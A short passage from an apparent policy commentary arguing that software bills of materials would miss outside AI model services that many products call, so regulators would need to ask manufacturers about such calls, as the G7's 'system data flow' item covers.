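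The same doubt about components arises here, since the article refers to software components. A larger problem is that many companies do not bundle a model with their products. If the other 80 products all sent their text to one outside company's model, that service would be absent from the SBOMs, and the survey would omit the most widely shared dependency after the common base. To find it, the authorities would have to ask manufacturers which outside models their products call, information that the G7's list includes under "system data flow".
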